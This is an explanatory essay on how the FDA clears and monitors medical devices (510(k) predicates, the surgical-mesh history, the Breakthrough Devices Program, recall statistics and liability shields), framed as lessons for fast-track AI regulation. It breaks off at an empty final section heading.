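# What fast-track approval of medical devices teaches about fast-track regulation of AI

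## How the FDA admits medical products and watches them afterwards

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States, and monitors those products once patients are using them. Medical devices include surgical masks, ventilators, pacemakers and some software. More than 190,000 distinct devices are in use in the country, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FDA does not require a clinical trial for every device. It has several routes to market, which differ in how much a company must prove before the first sale and how much it may prove later or not at all.

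AI policy now includes similar arrangements, which give firms early access in exchange for proof later. Some programmes let firms try out AI products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules temporarily waived, and some proposals would have officials vet the most capable models before release. The question here is what the people drafting these arrangements for AI can learn from the FDA's decades of experience with similar ones.

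### Risk classes

The FDA sorts devices into about 1,700 generic types and assigns each type to one of three classes, based on what the device is for and its risk to the patient or user (*Classify Your Medical Device*). Class I holds the least risky products, such as tongue depressors and elastic bandages. Class II includes powered wheelchairs. Class III is for devices that sustain life, go inside the body or could otherwise do serious harm, such as implantable pacemakers. In *How is My Medical Device Classified?*, FDA officer Kimberly Piermatteo gives the shares as 35% in class I, 53% in class II and 9% in class III, with the rest unclassified.

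Devices of every class are subject to what the FDA calls general controls. The maker must register with the agency, list its products, follow good manufacturing practice, label honestly and report injuries. Class II devices may also have special controls, such as a performance standard or a particular warning on the label. Most class I devices are subject only to the general controls, and their makers can start selling them without any review. Piermatteo puts the share of class I devices exempt from review at 93%, while the FDA's classification page puts it at 74%. A modest change in a product can put it in a different class. A manual stethoscope is a class I device and needs no review, but an electronic one is in class II and does.

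### Routes to market

The electronic stethoscope would go through 510(k) clearance, the usual route for class II devices, named after a section of the federal food and drug law. The maker has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* requires the new device to have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker's data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Those data are often bench measurements that involve no patients. The FDA usually decides within 90 days and does not typically inspect the factory first.

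The 510(k) standard is relative, because clearance establishes that a device is similar to an older one (the predicate) but not how good the older one was. The predicate may itself have been cleared through 510(k), or it may date from before 28 May 1976, when the modern device law took effect. After clearance, the maker is also the first to judge whether a later modification is significant enough to need a new application.

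Makers of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate can use the De Novo route. They must show that general controls, with special controls if needed, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that probable benefits outweigh probable risks. In September 2024, for example, the FDA used this route to authorise software that turns Apple's AirPods Pro headphones into a hearing aid. The authorisation followed a study of 118 people with mild to moderate hearing loss, in which those who fitted the device themselves perceived about as much benefit as those whose device a professional fitted. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency aims to decide within 150 review days, excluding time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions. A device authorised this way can serve as a predicate, so makers of similar devices can then use 510(k).

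Premarket approval (PMA) is the strictest route, and most class III devices must take it. The maker of a new pacemaker has to supply "valid scientific evidence" that it is safe and effective for its intended use, and showing that it resembles another pacemaker is not enough. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the application contains laboratory studies of toxicology, wear and shelf life, among other things, and clinical investigations that record complications, device failures and patients' complaints. Some types of class III device that date from before 1976 can still use 510(k), because the FDA has never called for PMA applications for them.

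Few new devices go through PMA. From 2008 to 2017, the FDA cleared an average of 2,825 new devices a year through 510(k) and approved 31 a year through PMA, according to *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021).

### What "faster" can mean

A regulator can get products to patients sooner by accepting less evidence. The clearest example is the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which usually lets a device that resembles an older one reach the market without a clinical trial. Nobody has to run the trial afterwards.

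The FDA can also speed up its review without requiring less evidence. It can move an application to the front of the queue, or meet the maker early and often so that the application is well prepared. In principle patients lose nothing, because officials read the same evidence sooner. But the agency has to find the staff to do this or accept some rushed reviews.

The FDA also lets companies postpone some evidence until after sale. Accelerated approval of drugs has the longest record of this. The FDA approves a drug on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, as tumour shrinkage does for survival, and the company commits to finishing a confirmatory trial later. Devices have a milder version. The FDA writes in its guidance that it may order a study after approval to provide "reasonable assurance, or the continued assurance" of safety and effectiveness.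 A PMA applicant is supposed to show reasonable assurance before approval, so the wording seems to allow some of that evidence to come later. Postponing evidence works only if the company does the study and somebody acts on a bad result.

Real programmes can mix faster review with changes to the evidence required. The Breakthrough Devices Program, which gives promising devices for serious conditions closer advice and faster review, is available on all three routes. In Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls*, Walter Johnson points out that the program's possible benefits also include changes to what the FDA expects from clinical trials, and that the agency does not publish which benefits a given device received. An outsider who knows only that a device had an expedited review therefore can't tell whether officials read the usual evidence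 faster or accepted less of it.

### What follows approval

The broadest duty after approval is to report adverse events to the FDA, meaning deaths, injuries or malfunctions that may involve a device. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They generally have up to 30 calendar days after learning of the event, and in some circumstances only five. Hospitals must report suspected device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but serious injuries normally only to the manufacturer, and they need not report malfunctions. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

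The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports each year, and most of them go into a public database, MAUDE. In *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, the FDA says that a report does not prove that the device caused the harm. It also says that the reports can't be used to work out how often a device fails, because many events go unreported and nobody knows how many times people used the device without trouble. A registry is a database that follows every patient who receives a type of device, whoever made it, so it supplies the missing denominator for calculating a failure rate.

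The FDA can also order research. A post-approval study is a condition that it attaches to a premarket approval, and a company that fails to comply may lose the approval, according to the FDA's *Post-Approval Studies Program*. A section 522 order makes a manufacturer study a device already on sale, and it can reach class II devices, most of which came through 510(k) with no such condition attached. The FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Program* lists four grounds, any one of which is enough:

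- failure of the device would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences;
- the FDA expects significant use in children;
- the device is meant to stay in the body for more than a year;
- the device sustains or supports life outside a hospital or similar facility.

When a problem is found, the usual remedy is a recall. In *What is a Medical Device Recall?* the FDA defines a recall as correcting or removing a device that violates the law the agency enforces. A correction may be a repair, a new label or a change of settings, so many recalled products never go back to the maker. With an artificial hip, the company often asks doctors to discuss with each patient whether taking it out is riskier than leaving it in.

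The FDA grades recalls by danger, from class I, the most serious, to class III, the least serious. This is the reverse of the numbering for device classes. The examples and shares below are from GAO, and the shares cover fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

| Recall class | Risk from using the device | Example | Share of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Heart pump catheters that pierced the wall of the left ventricle | 9% |
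| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Joint replacement parts in faulty bags that let them oxidise | 88% |
| III | Harm unlikely | Breathing circuit with the wrong expiry date on the packet | 3% |

Manufacturers start nearly all device recalls themselves, including all 3,934 that GAO counted in those five years. In 3,788 of these, the manufacturer had also found the fault. In 145, the FDA found it and told the firm, and in one, the FDA formally asked for the recall. In 1990, Congress gave the agency power to compel device recalls. The FDA has used that power four times, on a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution, and has not used it since 1992. When a manufacturer starts a recall, it also writes the recall plan, and FDA officials told GAO that they have no legal authority to impose changes on the plan.

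### How to read a recall rate

Later sections rely heavily on recall rates, which are easy to misread but are the most readily available measure of how devices fare after the FDA allows them on the market.

A faulty product is recalled only if someone notices the fault and acts on it. GAO describes a warming blanket for hypothermia patients that sometimes overheated and burned the skin. The manufacturer had not reported the burns, although the law required it to, and the FDA learned of them only when an investigator inspected the site in 2023. The recall began in December 2024. Until then, anyone counting recalls would have classed the blanket as a product with no known problem. Differences in detection can also distort comparisons between routes to market. Dubin and colleagues found a higher recall rate among PMA devices than among 510(k) devices, and noted that PMA devices are riskier by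 definition and more often subject to studies and surveillance after approval. Better detection may therefore explain some of the gap.

The length of follow-up matters as much. In an invented example, researchers follow two groups of 100 devices, group A for two years and group B for ten. In both groups, each device that has not yet had a recall has a 5% chance of its first one in any given year. The expected share of devices with a recall after *t* years is 1 − 0.95^*t*, or about 10% for group A and 40% for group B. The devices are equally reliable, but group B looks four times as bad because researchers followed it for longer.

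The solution is to divide by time at risk, which is the total time devices spend on the market before a first recall or the end of the study. That is about 195 device-years for group A and 802 for group B. We can add a group C with the same faults as the others and ten years of follow-up, but with monitoring so poor that half the recalls that should happen never do.

| Group | Years followed | Devices with a recall, out of 100 | First recalls per 100 device-years |
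|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| C, poorly monitored | 10 | 22 | 2.5 |

Dividing recalls by follow-up time gives A and B the same rate. C then looks twice as safe as either, because people missed half its faults. Until someone corrects for short follow-up, a young programme's raw recall count will nearly always make it look safer than it is. Poor detection is harder to correct for, because the missing recalls aren't in the data.

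Recall figures also depend on what is counted. A single recall may cover many sizes and models of one product, and the FDA tracks both the recall and the products. Capsul News, a trade newsletter, reported in *Milestone Monday* (2026) that a 28% jump in the FDA's device recall records shrank to 2.5% when the records were grouped into distinct events. Counts of devices vary too. Dubin and colleagues counted 310 PMA devices over ten years, of which about 5% had a class I recall. An earlier study by Somberg and colleagues counted nearly 6,000 over nine years and put the probability of such a recall at 0.45%. Dubin's group suspects that the earlier study counted each supplement, the paperwork for a change to an approved device, as a separate device.

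Even a careful recall rate is a stand-in for what patients care about, much as tumour shrinkage is. Bayer took Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, off the market after major safety concerns but never formally recalled it, so it doesn't appear in the recall figures. A recall's class can also mislead, because it reflects the hazard to a user but not the number of users. Dubin and colleagues compare the DePuy ASR, a metal-on-metal hip implant, with a surgical stapler that the FDA cleared in the same year. The stapler had a class I recall and the hip only a class II, but they judge that the hip did significantly more damage to public health.

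## Clearance by likeness to an older device: the 510(k) pathway

Diana Zuckerman, a Washington advocate of more device testing, told Bloomberg that the 510(k) pathway had gone from screening low-risk products, such as surgical drapes, to letting joint implants and vaginal mesh onto the market (Nussbaum and Voreacos, 2011, *J&J Vaginal Mesh Approved by FDA Based on Older Recalled Device*). Mesh is a good case to study because many of the application summaries are public and researchers have traced how the products descend from earlier ones.

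### How a maker shows equivalence

An applicant has to match the predicate in intended use, technology and performance. Boston Scientific did so in August 1996 for the product it sold as the ProteGen sling, the first mesh designed specifically for incontinence and implanted through the vagina. Innolitics' *SURGICAL FABRICS* reproduces the company's short public summary.

Because ProteGen was the first of its kind, no predicate existed for the same operation. Boston Scientific instead named five other products, including hernia meshes and a fabric used in heart surgery, and described the purpose broadly enough to cover them all. Like the older products, ProteGen would reinforce weak soft tissue, in this case around the bladder, vagina and rectum.

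The summary describes the technology as polymer fibres, woven or knitted and cut into patches, and mentions no difference from the predicates. Its two sentences on performance testing say that Boston Scientific compared the product with its predicates and found it equivalent on the characteristics tested, but the summary doesn't name those characteristics or give any figures. Innolitics classes the evidence as bench testing only. The FDA cleared the product on 15 November 1996, 95 days after the date on the application, without requiring anyone to find out whether women with the implant did better than women without it.

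### From ProteGen to dozens of other meshes

In October 1997 Ethicon, part of Johnson & Johnson, applied to sell Tension Free Vaginal Tape (TVT), with ProteGen as its only predicate. *Biomaterials in urinary incontinence and treatment of their complications* describes ProteGen as a polyester weave impregnated with cow collagen and anchored to bone. TVT was a polypropylene tape with two steel needles attached. In the summary reproduced in Innolitics' *PUBOUURETHRAL SLING*, Ethicon called the two devices technologically the same because both "are meshes that provide pubourethral support". The FDA cleared TVT on 28 January 1998, 90 days after receiving the application.

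Accounts differ on whether anyone had tested TVT in people by then. Nussbaum and Voreacos write that Johnson & Johnson did not have to do so. Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017), in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, found no clinical trial evidence in the applications for any of the meshes they traced, including TVT. Ethicon's summary does mention clinical evaluations in which the device worked as intended, but it gives no results or number of patients, so a reader can't check the claim.

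Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen on 17 March 1999, less than 14 months after the FDA had cleared TVT (Akre 2016, *ProteGen*). The company pulled about 20,000 slings after 123 reports of problems, including pain and erosion of vaginal tissue. TVT stayed on sale and became a predicate for Covidien's IVS Tunneller and American Medical Systems' Sparc sling, which became predicates for later models. Nussbaum and Voreacos could not find out whether the recall had led the FDA to look again at any of the other meshes.

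TVT and similar slings turned out well for incontinence. According to the FDA and its outside advisers, trials lasting up to a year had established by 2011 that the standard slings were safe and effective. About 70 to 80% of women had a successful result at one year, similar to surgery without mesh, and the mesh eroded in about 2%. The change of material may have helped, in which case TVT succeeded partly because of a difference that Ethicon's summary passed over. The *Biomaterials* review cites a pooled analysis that found erosion in 2.6 to 4.8% of patients with TVT and 7.7% of those with polyester or silicone slings, though many of the underlying studies did not clearly separate the types of erosion.

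The results were worse for prolapse, in which pelvic organs slump into the vagina. Manufacturers used the same chain of comparisons to get prolapse meshes cleared, and in 2011 the FDA warned of serious complications and said it was unclear whether the meshes had any benefit over traditional surgery. Heneghan and colleagues traced 61 devices back to ProteGen and to one of its predicates, Mersilene, which surgeons had used on hernias since 1954. Every first randomised trial they could date was published after the device was cleared, by a median of five years and in one case by 14. The FDA had learned very little from likeness to ProteGen about either the slings that worked or the prolapse meshes that caused trouble.

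Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the chains of predicates behind all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate, but its full ancestry included 33 devices over about seven generations. Of the 74 meshes whose makers named a predicate, 52 led back to just six products that were on sale before 1976, when the law did not require makers to prove safety or effectiveness. The other 22 led back to devices with no predicate on public record.

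An applicant compares its device only with the predicates it names, so small differences can add up over generations of devices, a problem known as predicate creep. Suppose reviewers accept a mesh up to 10% stiffer than its predicate. After seven generations, a mesh could be about 1.95 times (1.1^7) as stiff as the original, even though no applicant reported a difference of more than 10%. Zargar and Carr give metal-on-metal hip implants as a real example of predicate creep.

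They also found that 12 of the 74 meshes (16%) descended from three products that their makers recalled for design or material flaws after three to five years on sale. The true share is probably higher. The three do not include ProteGen, whose 1996 application has 103 descendants in the same network.

### Predicates with recalls of their own

A company may cite a recalled device as a predicate, even if the recall was class I. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, reported in 2011 that about 29% of devices cleared through 510(k) were no longer on the market. The FDA often could not say why, and companies could still cite these devices as predicates.

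Two studies published in the medical journal JAMA on 10 January 2023 examined how recalls of a predicate relate to recalls of the devices based on it. Everhart and colleagues analysed 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. Schmitt (2023) reported in *Expert* that 4,007 of these, or about 11%, had a class I or class II recall. According to MedTech Dive, devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to have a recall. That implies a risk of about one in five. Devices with older predicates had fewer recalls.

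The companion study, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), started from 156 cleared devices that had class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those 127 (44.1%) had cited a predicate with a class I recall of its own. That share can't show added risk without a comparison group, so the study also compared devices descended from predicates with class I recalls against matched controls. The descendants had 6.4 times the risk of a later class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40). Dubin and colleagues put the risk of such a recall at only 0.9% over nine years for 510(k) devices in general, so a sixfold increase would bring it to very roughly 6%.

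Inherited flaws would produce this pattern, but so would a hazardous type of product, because its old and new models would both tend to be recalled whether or not the new one copied the old one's fault. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it.

A ban on recalled predicates would also fail to prevent most recalls. By Schmitt's account, only 6.1% of the 4,007 recalled devices in Everhart's study had cited a predicate with a recall. Even if a ban had prevented all of those recalls, more than 3,700 devices would still have been recalled. The 44% figure is much higher, perhaps because class I recalls cluster in a few kinds of product, and perhaps because the study behind it seems to have counted a predicate's recall regardless of when it happened. The companion study called for stronger safeguards on the choice of predicate, while Everhart's team wrote that regulators would have to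 weigh several factors before changing the rules.

### Why the stricter route has the higher recall rate

Dubin and colleagues followed devices that reached the market from 2008 to 2017 until the end of 2019. They found that 510(k) devices were recalled less often than those that went through premarket approval (PMA), though the reverse might be expected if lighter review lets more faulty products through.

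| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated risk of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated risk of a class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

About 97% of the recalled devices had come through 510(k), but at any given time, a PMA device not yet recalled was 2.7 times as likely to be recalled as a comparable 510(k) device. For class I recalls the ratio was 7.3, with a wide confidence interval (4.4 to 12.1) because only 16 PMA devices had a class I recall.

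Both findings hold because the FDA cleared 91 devices through 510(k) for every one it approved through PMA. A 510(k) device was about 40% as likely to be recalled as a PMA device, so there were still about 36 recalled 510(k) devices for each recalled PMA device (91 × 0.4). Several earlier studies had looked only at recalled products, not at how many devices each route had let through, and had concluded that 510(k) was riskier.

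The recall rate for PMA devices is higher partly because they are riskier and are monitored more closely after approval. The sort of fault that may only be a nuisance in a powered wheelchair can kill in a pacemaker. The recall rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how well PMA works.

Recall rates also vary widely among devices that went through the same review. In Dubin's data, 16.1% of radiology devices cleared through 510(k) had a recall, compared with 2.6% of physical medicine devices. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026) covers 48,376 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 and reports a recall rate of 6.2% for plastic surgery devices and 11.4% for the rest. Because rates differ this much within one pathway, a comparison between pathways can't isolate the effect of lighter review.

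A better test would put the same devices through both reviews, and prolapse mesh comes close. In 2016 the FDA moved it from class II to class III, so products that had entered through 510(k) now needed PMA. Boston Scientific and Coloplast applied for approval of three products, but in April 2019 the FDA refused all three because it lacked reasonable assurance that they were safe and effective, and ordered the companies to stop selling them. In studies the FDA had ordered after the products went on sale, women with the mesh did about as well after three years as women who had surgery without it. The FDA stood by its decision because mesh has added risks, such as erosion, and the studies showed no extra benefit.

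In this case the lighter review admitted products that failed the stricter one. But the FDA had singled out prolapse mesh because of years of complaints, so the mesh's record can't be used to estimate how many ordinary 510(k) devices would fail PMA.

### Little testing before sale and little study after it

Heart and circulatory devices account for about a third of all class I recalls. *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices Between 2013 and 2022* (See et al., 2024) examined the evidence supporting the recalled devices. It identified 137 recalls affecting 157 devices, 112 cleared through 510(k) and 45 approved through PMA. Flawed design was the most common cause, at 31% of recalls, and the median recall affected 7,649 units.

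Makers had tested only 30 of the 157 devices (19.1%) in patients before sale. They had tested seven of the 112 devices cleared through 510(k), 17 of the 20 with original premarket approval (PMA), and only six of the 25 approved through PMA supplements, which cover changes to an already approved device. Most of the studies measured a surrogate endpoint.

The gap was even wider after the devices went on sale. The FDA had required post-approval studies for 22 of the 45 PMA devices, although 14 of those studies were delayed. It had required surveillance for none of the 112 510(k) devices. Because the required studies might turn up faults, this difference supports the suggestion that closer monitoring explains part of the higher PMA recall rate.

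See's team did not compare these devices with ones that weren't recalled, so its figures can't show that a trial would have prevented any of the recalls. The FDA's public summaries may also leave out some tests. Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, still thought the study did not go far enough. In an editorial quoted in Healio's *Premarket research not conducted for many CV devices* (2024), he pointed out that the FDA would never let a company skip trials of a new statin because it resembled an older one, and argued for regulating devices more like drugs.

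### The defence of the pathway

Eric Henry, a regulatory adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, told Schmitt that the JAMA studies were not alarming. Many recalls are corrections, after which the device is sound again and a reasonable predicate. Even a class I recall may result from a later change by the maker. An applicant also can't know whether its predicate will be recalled.

These are fair objections to treating the companion study's figure of 6.4 as a measure of inherited flaws. They are weaker against Everhart's result, which concerned predicates with several recalls still open. Henry also argued that any cleared predicate on the market has already been judged safe and effective. This is less convincing because clearance establishes only that a device is like an older one. Still, Henry called the studies a "warning shot" and advised manufacturers to keep monitoring their predicates,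 and the devices those were based on, for problems.

Ginger Glaser of American Medical Systems, a mesh maker, told Nussbaum and Voreacos that newer devices were much improved, so a problem with one did not mean a problem with all. Johnson & Johnson cited more than 13 years of clinical data on TVT, and later evidence has largely supported the company on that device. But the two reporters noted that the manufacturers now stressing the differences between their devices had earlier avoided clinical tests by calling them similar.

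The best argument for the pathway may be that it lets the FDA clear thousands of devices a year. For many small revisions, a new trial would be expensive and provide little new information. Everhart and colleagues themselves credit the pathway with letting companies improve devices quickly, step by step. By Dubin's estimate, about 99% of cleared devices go nine years without a class I recall, although recalls don't capture all harm.

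In 2011 the Institute of Medicine recommended phasing out the 510(k) pathway. Zargar and Carr also want to replace it, but they base their case on implants that can do irreversible damage, and they would require clinical data for those. Requiring clinical data only for such implants seems to fit the evidence better than abolishing the pathway. The requirement would have covered the prolapse meshes, while makers of low-risk products could have carried on as before.

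### What the FDA has changed since 2023

On 7 September 2023 the FDA issued three draft guidances, which its staff presented in *CDRH's New Draft Guidances to Continue to Modernize the 510(k) Program* (2023). They cover implants, the choice of predicate, and when a 510(k) application needs clinical data. The guidance on predicates, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, recommends four practices, including preferring a predicate that the FDA cleared using well-established test methods and that has had no design-related recall.

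The FDA had earlier considered discouraging old predicates. It dropped the idea after public comments, according to RegDesk, partly because an older implant may have a longer safety record. Everhart's finding that devices with older predicates had fewer recalls is consistent with that reasoning. The agency also wants applicants to describe their predicates' features in the public summary. That would help outsiders trace a chain of predicates, though Zargar and Carr had asked the FDA to publish each device's full ancestry.

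Avoiding recalled predicates would not have kept TVT off the market, because the FDA cleared it before Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen. The same problem is likely to recur, because new meshes in Zargar and Carr's network cited predicates that were on average only four and a half years old. The three recalled meshes had been on sale for about that long before their flaws led to a recall.

The FDA's advice on predicates is still a draft and has no legal force. Early in 2026 the guidance was still on the FDA's "Under Construction" list, and in July MedDeviceGuide's *FDA 510(k) Predicate Best Practices* was still based on the 2023 draft. Even a final version would be a recommendation, and companies could decline to follow it if they met the legal requirements another way. Only Congress could make a major change to the pathway.

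## Faster review of novel devices: the Breakthrough Devices Program

The 510(k) pathway favours devices that closely resemble older ones. Through the Breakthrough Devices Program, the FDA gives extra help to makers of devices that seem likely to work better than older ones. Congress set up the program in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, mostly by writing into law a scheme the FDA had started the year before.

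A designated device must still go through one of the three ordinary routes to market. By the end of 2025, the FDA had designated 1,246 devices and authorised 185 of them for sale. The FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* lists 1,320 designated and 210 authorised by 30 June 2026. The authorised devices include replacement heart valves, a test for traumatic brain injury and software that assesses bone density from medical images. Neuralink's brain implant for people with paralysis has the designation, but the FDA had not authorised it by 30 June 2026.

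### Who qualifies and what designation gives

A device must offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of a disease that threatens life or causes irreversible disability. It must also meet at least one of four further conditions:

- it represents a breakthrough technology;
- no approved or cleared alternative exists;
- it has significant advantages over the alternatives;
- its availability is in patients' best interest.

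The bar for designation is low because companies apply before they have finished testing. Johnson (2026) explains in *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?* that the FDA asks only for a "reasonable expectation" that the device could be more effective than standard care, which a company can show without a clinical study. The FDA answers within 60 days, and the law says it "shall" designate a device that meets the criteria, so officials have little room to refuse. They granted 12 designations in fiscal year 2016 and 165 in 2024.

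Every designated device gets priority review, and its maker gets quicker answers from reviewers and access to senior officials. The company can also ask for a "sprint" discussion of one difficult question, or for a binding agreement on how it will run its trial.

The FDA may also accept more flexible trial designs, including ones that rely on surrogate endpoints. For devices that need PMA, it may tolerate more uncertainty about benefits and risks, let the company collect some clinical data after the device goes on sale, and put off inspecting the factory until after approval.

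Scott Whitaker, who heads the device makers' trade association AdvaMed, denied in The Washington Times (2026) that any of this amounts to a shortcut or weaker standards. The legal standard does stay the same, but it is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, and the FDA decides how much evidence meets it. Whitaker also argued that the process must be rigorous because only a small fraction of designated devices reach the market. That fraction was about 15% at the end of 2025, but it is a poor measure of rigour because many of the remaining devices are probably still in development. Among the 46 devices for which Johnson could find both dates, authorisation came an average of 3.2 years after designation.

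Designation also has commercial value. In January 2021, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, adopted a rule that would have covered nearly all authorised breakthrough devices for up to four years. The next administration withdrew the rule that year, and a narrower 2024 scheme accepts about five devices a year. Johnson cites reporting by STAT, a health news outlet, that some companies had withdrawn finished applications from the FDA to seek designation first. A letter to The Washington Times objected to Whitaker's call for faster payment, arguing that the government should not pay for many devices until they are proven safe and effective.

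### What stays confidential

Until the FDA authorises a device, it generally can't reveal whether the maker applied for breakthrough designation or received it, unless the maker has made that public. The agency lists authorised breakthrough devices on its website, but it began doing so only in 2022, after journalists questioned the secrecy, according to Stanford Law School.

The FDA discloses little more once a device is on sale. Johnson searched the public summaries for the 160 breakthrough devices authorised by 30 June 2025 and found that only 51 mentioned the designation. Of those, 18 gave no reason for it, and some of the others cited the criteria only by number. The share of devices with a published reason fell from five of ten in 2018 to six of 44 in 2024. Only three PMA summaries noted whether or how the program had changed the trial design or other rules, and only one gave any detail.

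Over half of the breakthrough devices authorised in 2024 came through the 510(k) route, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Without published reasons, it is unclear how these devices also qualified as breakthroughs. The most likely explanation is that many qualified on grounds other than new technology. In the reasons that Johnson found, patients' best interest was the most common of the four further conditions.

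One example is a spinal implant from Carlsmed, 3D-printed to fit each patient. The FDA cleared it on bench and engineering tests alone, according to *Breakthrough Devices*, by the National Center for Health Research, an advocacy group. The centre points out that Carlsmed submitted no study comparing its patients' results with those of patients given other implants, although greater effectiveness is the first condition for breakthrough designation.

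### The evidence behind breakthrough treatments

Kushal Kadakia of Harvard Medical School and colleagues published *FDA Authorization of Therapeutic Devices Under the Breakthrough Devices Program* in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2025. The Ohio State University College of Medicine's *Research examines FDA-designated “breakthrough” devices* calls the paper the first comprehensive evaluation of the program, though some of the research team work at the college. *Study: Some breakthrough-designated devices have limited evidence supporting safety, effectiveness* (Craven, 2025) reports the paper's main figures.

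The team examined 75 devices that treat disease, leaving out diagnostic tests. The FDA authorised them between January 2016 and September 2024, 34 through PMA, 24 through 510(k) and 17 through De Novo. Eight of the 75 reached the market without any clinical testing.

The other 67 devices had 75 pivotal studies. These studies had 81 primary endpoints (the main results used to judge a device), of which 40 (49.4%) were surrogates. The median follow-up was six months, which is short for an implant that may stay in the body for years. Companies randomised patients in 39 of the 75 studies and used blinding in 34.

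Many of the results were also weak. The studies statistically tested 66 of the 81 primary endpoints, and the devices met 54 of those. The FDA authorised the devices even though a third of the primary endpoints (27) were either missed or not statistically tested.

After authorisation, the FDA required 46 further studies covering 30 of the 75 devices, and none for the other 45. Nineteen of the 46 studies (41.3%) were delayed. Craven gives the total as 40, but the percentage is correct only for 46. Kadakia's team noted that most of these later studies also used surrogate endpoints, so even a study finished on time might not show whether patients were better off. Nine of the 75 devices (12%) were recalled, after a mean of 2.4 years on the market.

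The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that breakthrough devices have weaker evidence than similar devices without the designation. They may well have more evidence. Even if all eight untested devices came through 510(k), 16 of the 24 breakthrough treatments on that route had some clinical testing. In the study of recalled heart devices by See's team, seven of the 112 devices cleared through 510(k) did.

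However, some of that testing may have been limited. The National Center for Health Research looked at 49 breakthrough treatments for adults that the FDA had cleared through 510(k) and found that only eight had a trial listed in the federal registry of clinical trials. Another 17 had other clinical data, which in many cases included data on the older device used for comparison.

### Recalls and the shield from injury suits

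Johnson counted recalls among all 160 breakthrough devices authorised by mid-2025, including diagnostic tests, and found that 17 (10.6%) had been recalled at least once. Sixteen of these had only class II recalls. The only class I recall involved Medtronic's Harmony heart valve system, which the FDA had approved in March 2021. The catheter that surgeons use to put the valve in place could break during the procedure. The fault affected six patients and injured at least one, though not fatally, and the recall followed in April 2022.

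The share of devices with a recall will probably rise, because 117 of the 160 reached the market in 2022 or later. Johnson may also have missed a class I recall. The National Center for Health Research describes one from 2024, of an app that controls Omnipod insulin pumps and could read a dose of 0.2 units as 2.0. The Omnipod 5 is on the FDA's breakthrough list, but the centre doesn't say clearly which model's app had the fault.

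Whether an injured patient can sue the maker depends largely on how the device reached the market. Americans hurt by a faulty product can usually bring a claim under state law, such as negligence. But the 1976 device law bars states from setting device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Courts have treated a successful injury claim as a kind of state requirement, because it penalises a company for not making or labelling its product differently.

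In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient's claims over a failed pacemaker proceed. The pacemaker had been cleared through 510(k), and the Court reasoned that this route tests equivalence rather than safety, so no federal requirement conflicted with the claims. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that had PMA and burst inside a patient during surgery. The Court held that PMA does impose safety requirements on the particular device, and that these displace state claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of implied warranty. A claim can still survive if the state duty matches a federal one, but patients have struggled to win on that basis. The Supreme Court has not decided how the rule applies to De Novo devices.

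No court had ruled on breakthrough devices when Johnson wrote. He expects those with premarket approval (PMA) to keep their protection against state tort claims, because the justices in *Riegel* assumed that the FDA's review was rigorous and did not ask how good the evidence for a given device was.

Johnson objects to combining the shield with expedited review. Review before sale is supposed to keep dangerous products off the market, while liability gives companies a reason to keep looking for faults and compensates people they have hurt. A breakthrough device with PMA may face less of both, even though people understand the risks of novel devices least. The two overlap closely because PMA is the only route on which the program lets companies postpone clinical data until after sale, and also the only one on which the shield is settled law.

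He proposes that Congress lift the shield when the FDA approves such a device and restore it once the company has completed its required studies to the agency's satisfaction. Companies would then have a financial reason to finish on time, which they seem to need, given the delays Kadakia's team found. The proposal would be less useful for a device with no required study, unless Congress also told the FDA to order one.

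Companies value the shield because it makes their legal risks predictable, and removing it might discourage some from developing risky but useful devices. Johnson accepts that drastic reform may not be necessary yet, since he found only one reported injury linked to a class I recall. Most of the breakthrough devices authorised in 2024 also lack the shield, because they came through 510(k). His argument rests mainly on how the incentives combine, and he thinks the same reasoning should guide lawmakers considering regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under supervision.

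### Whether faster review causes recalls

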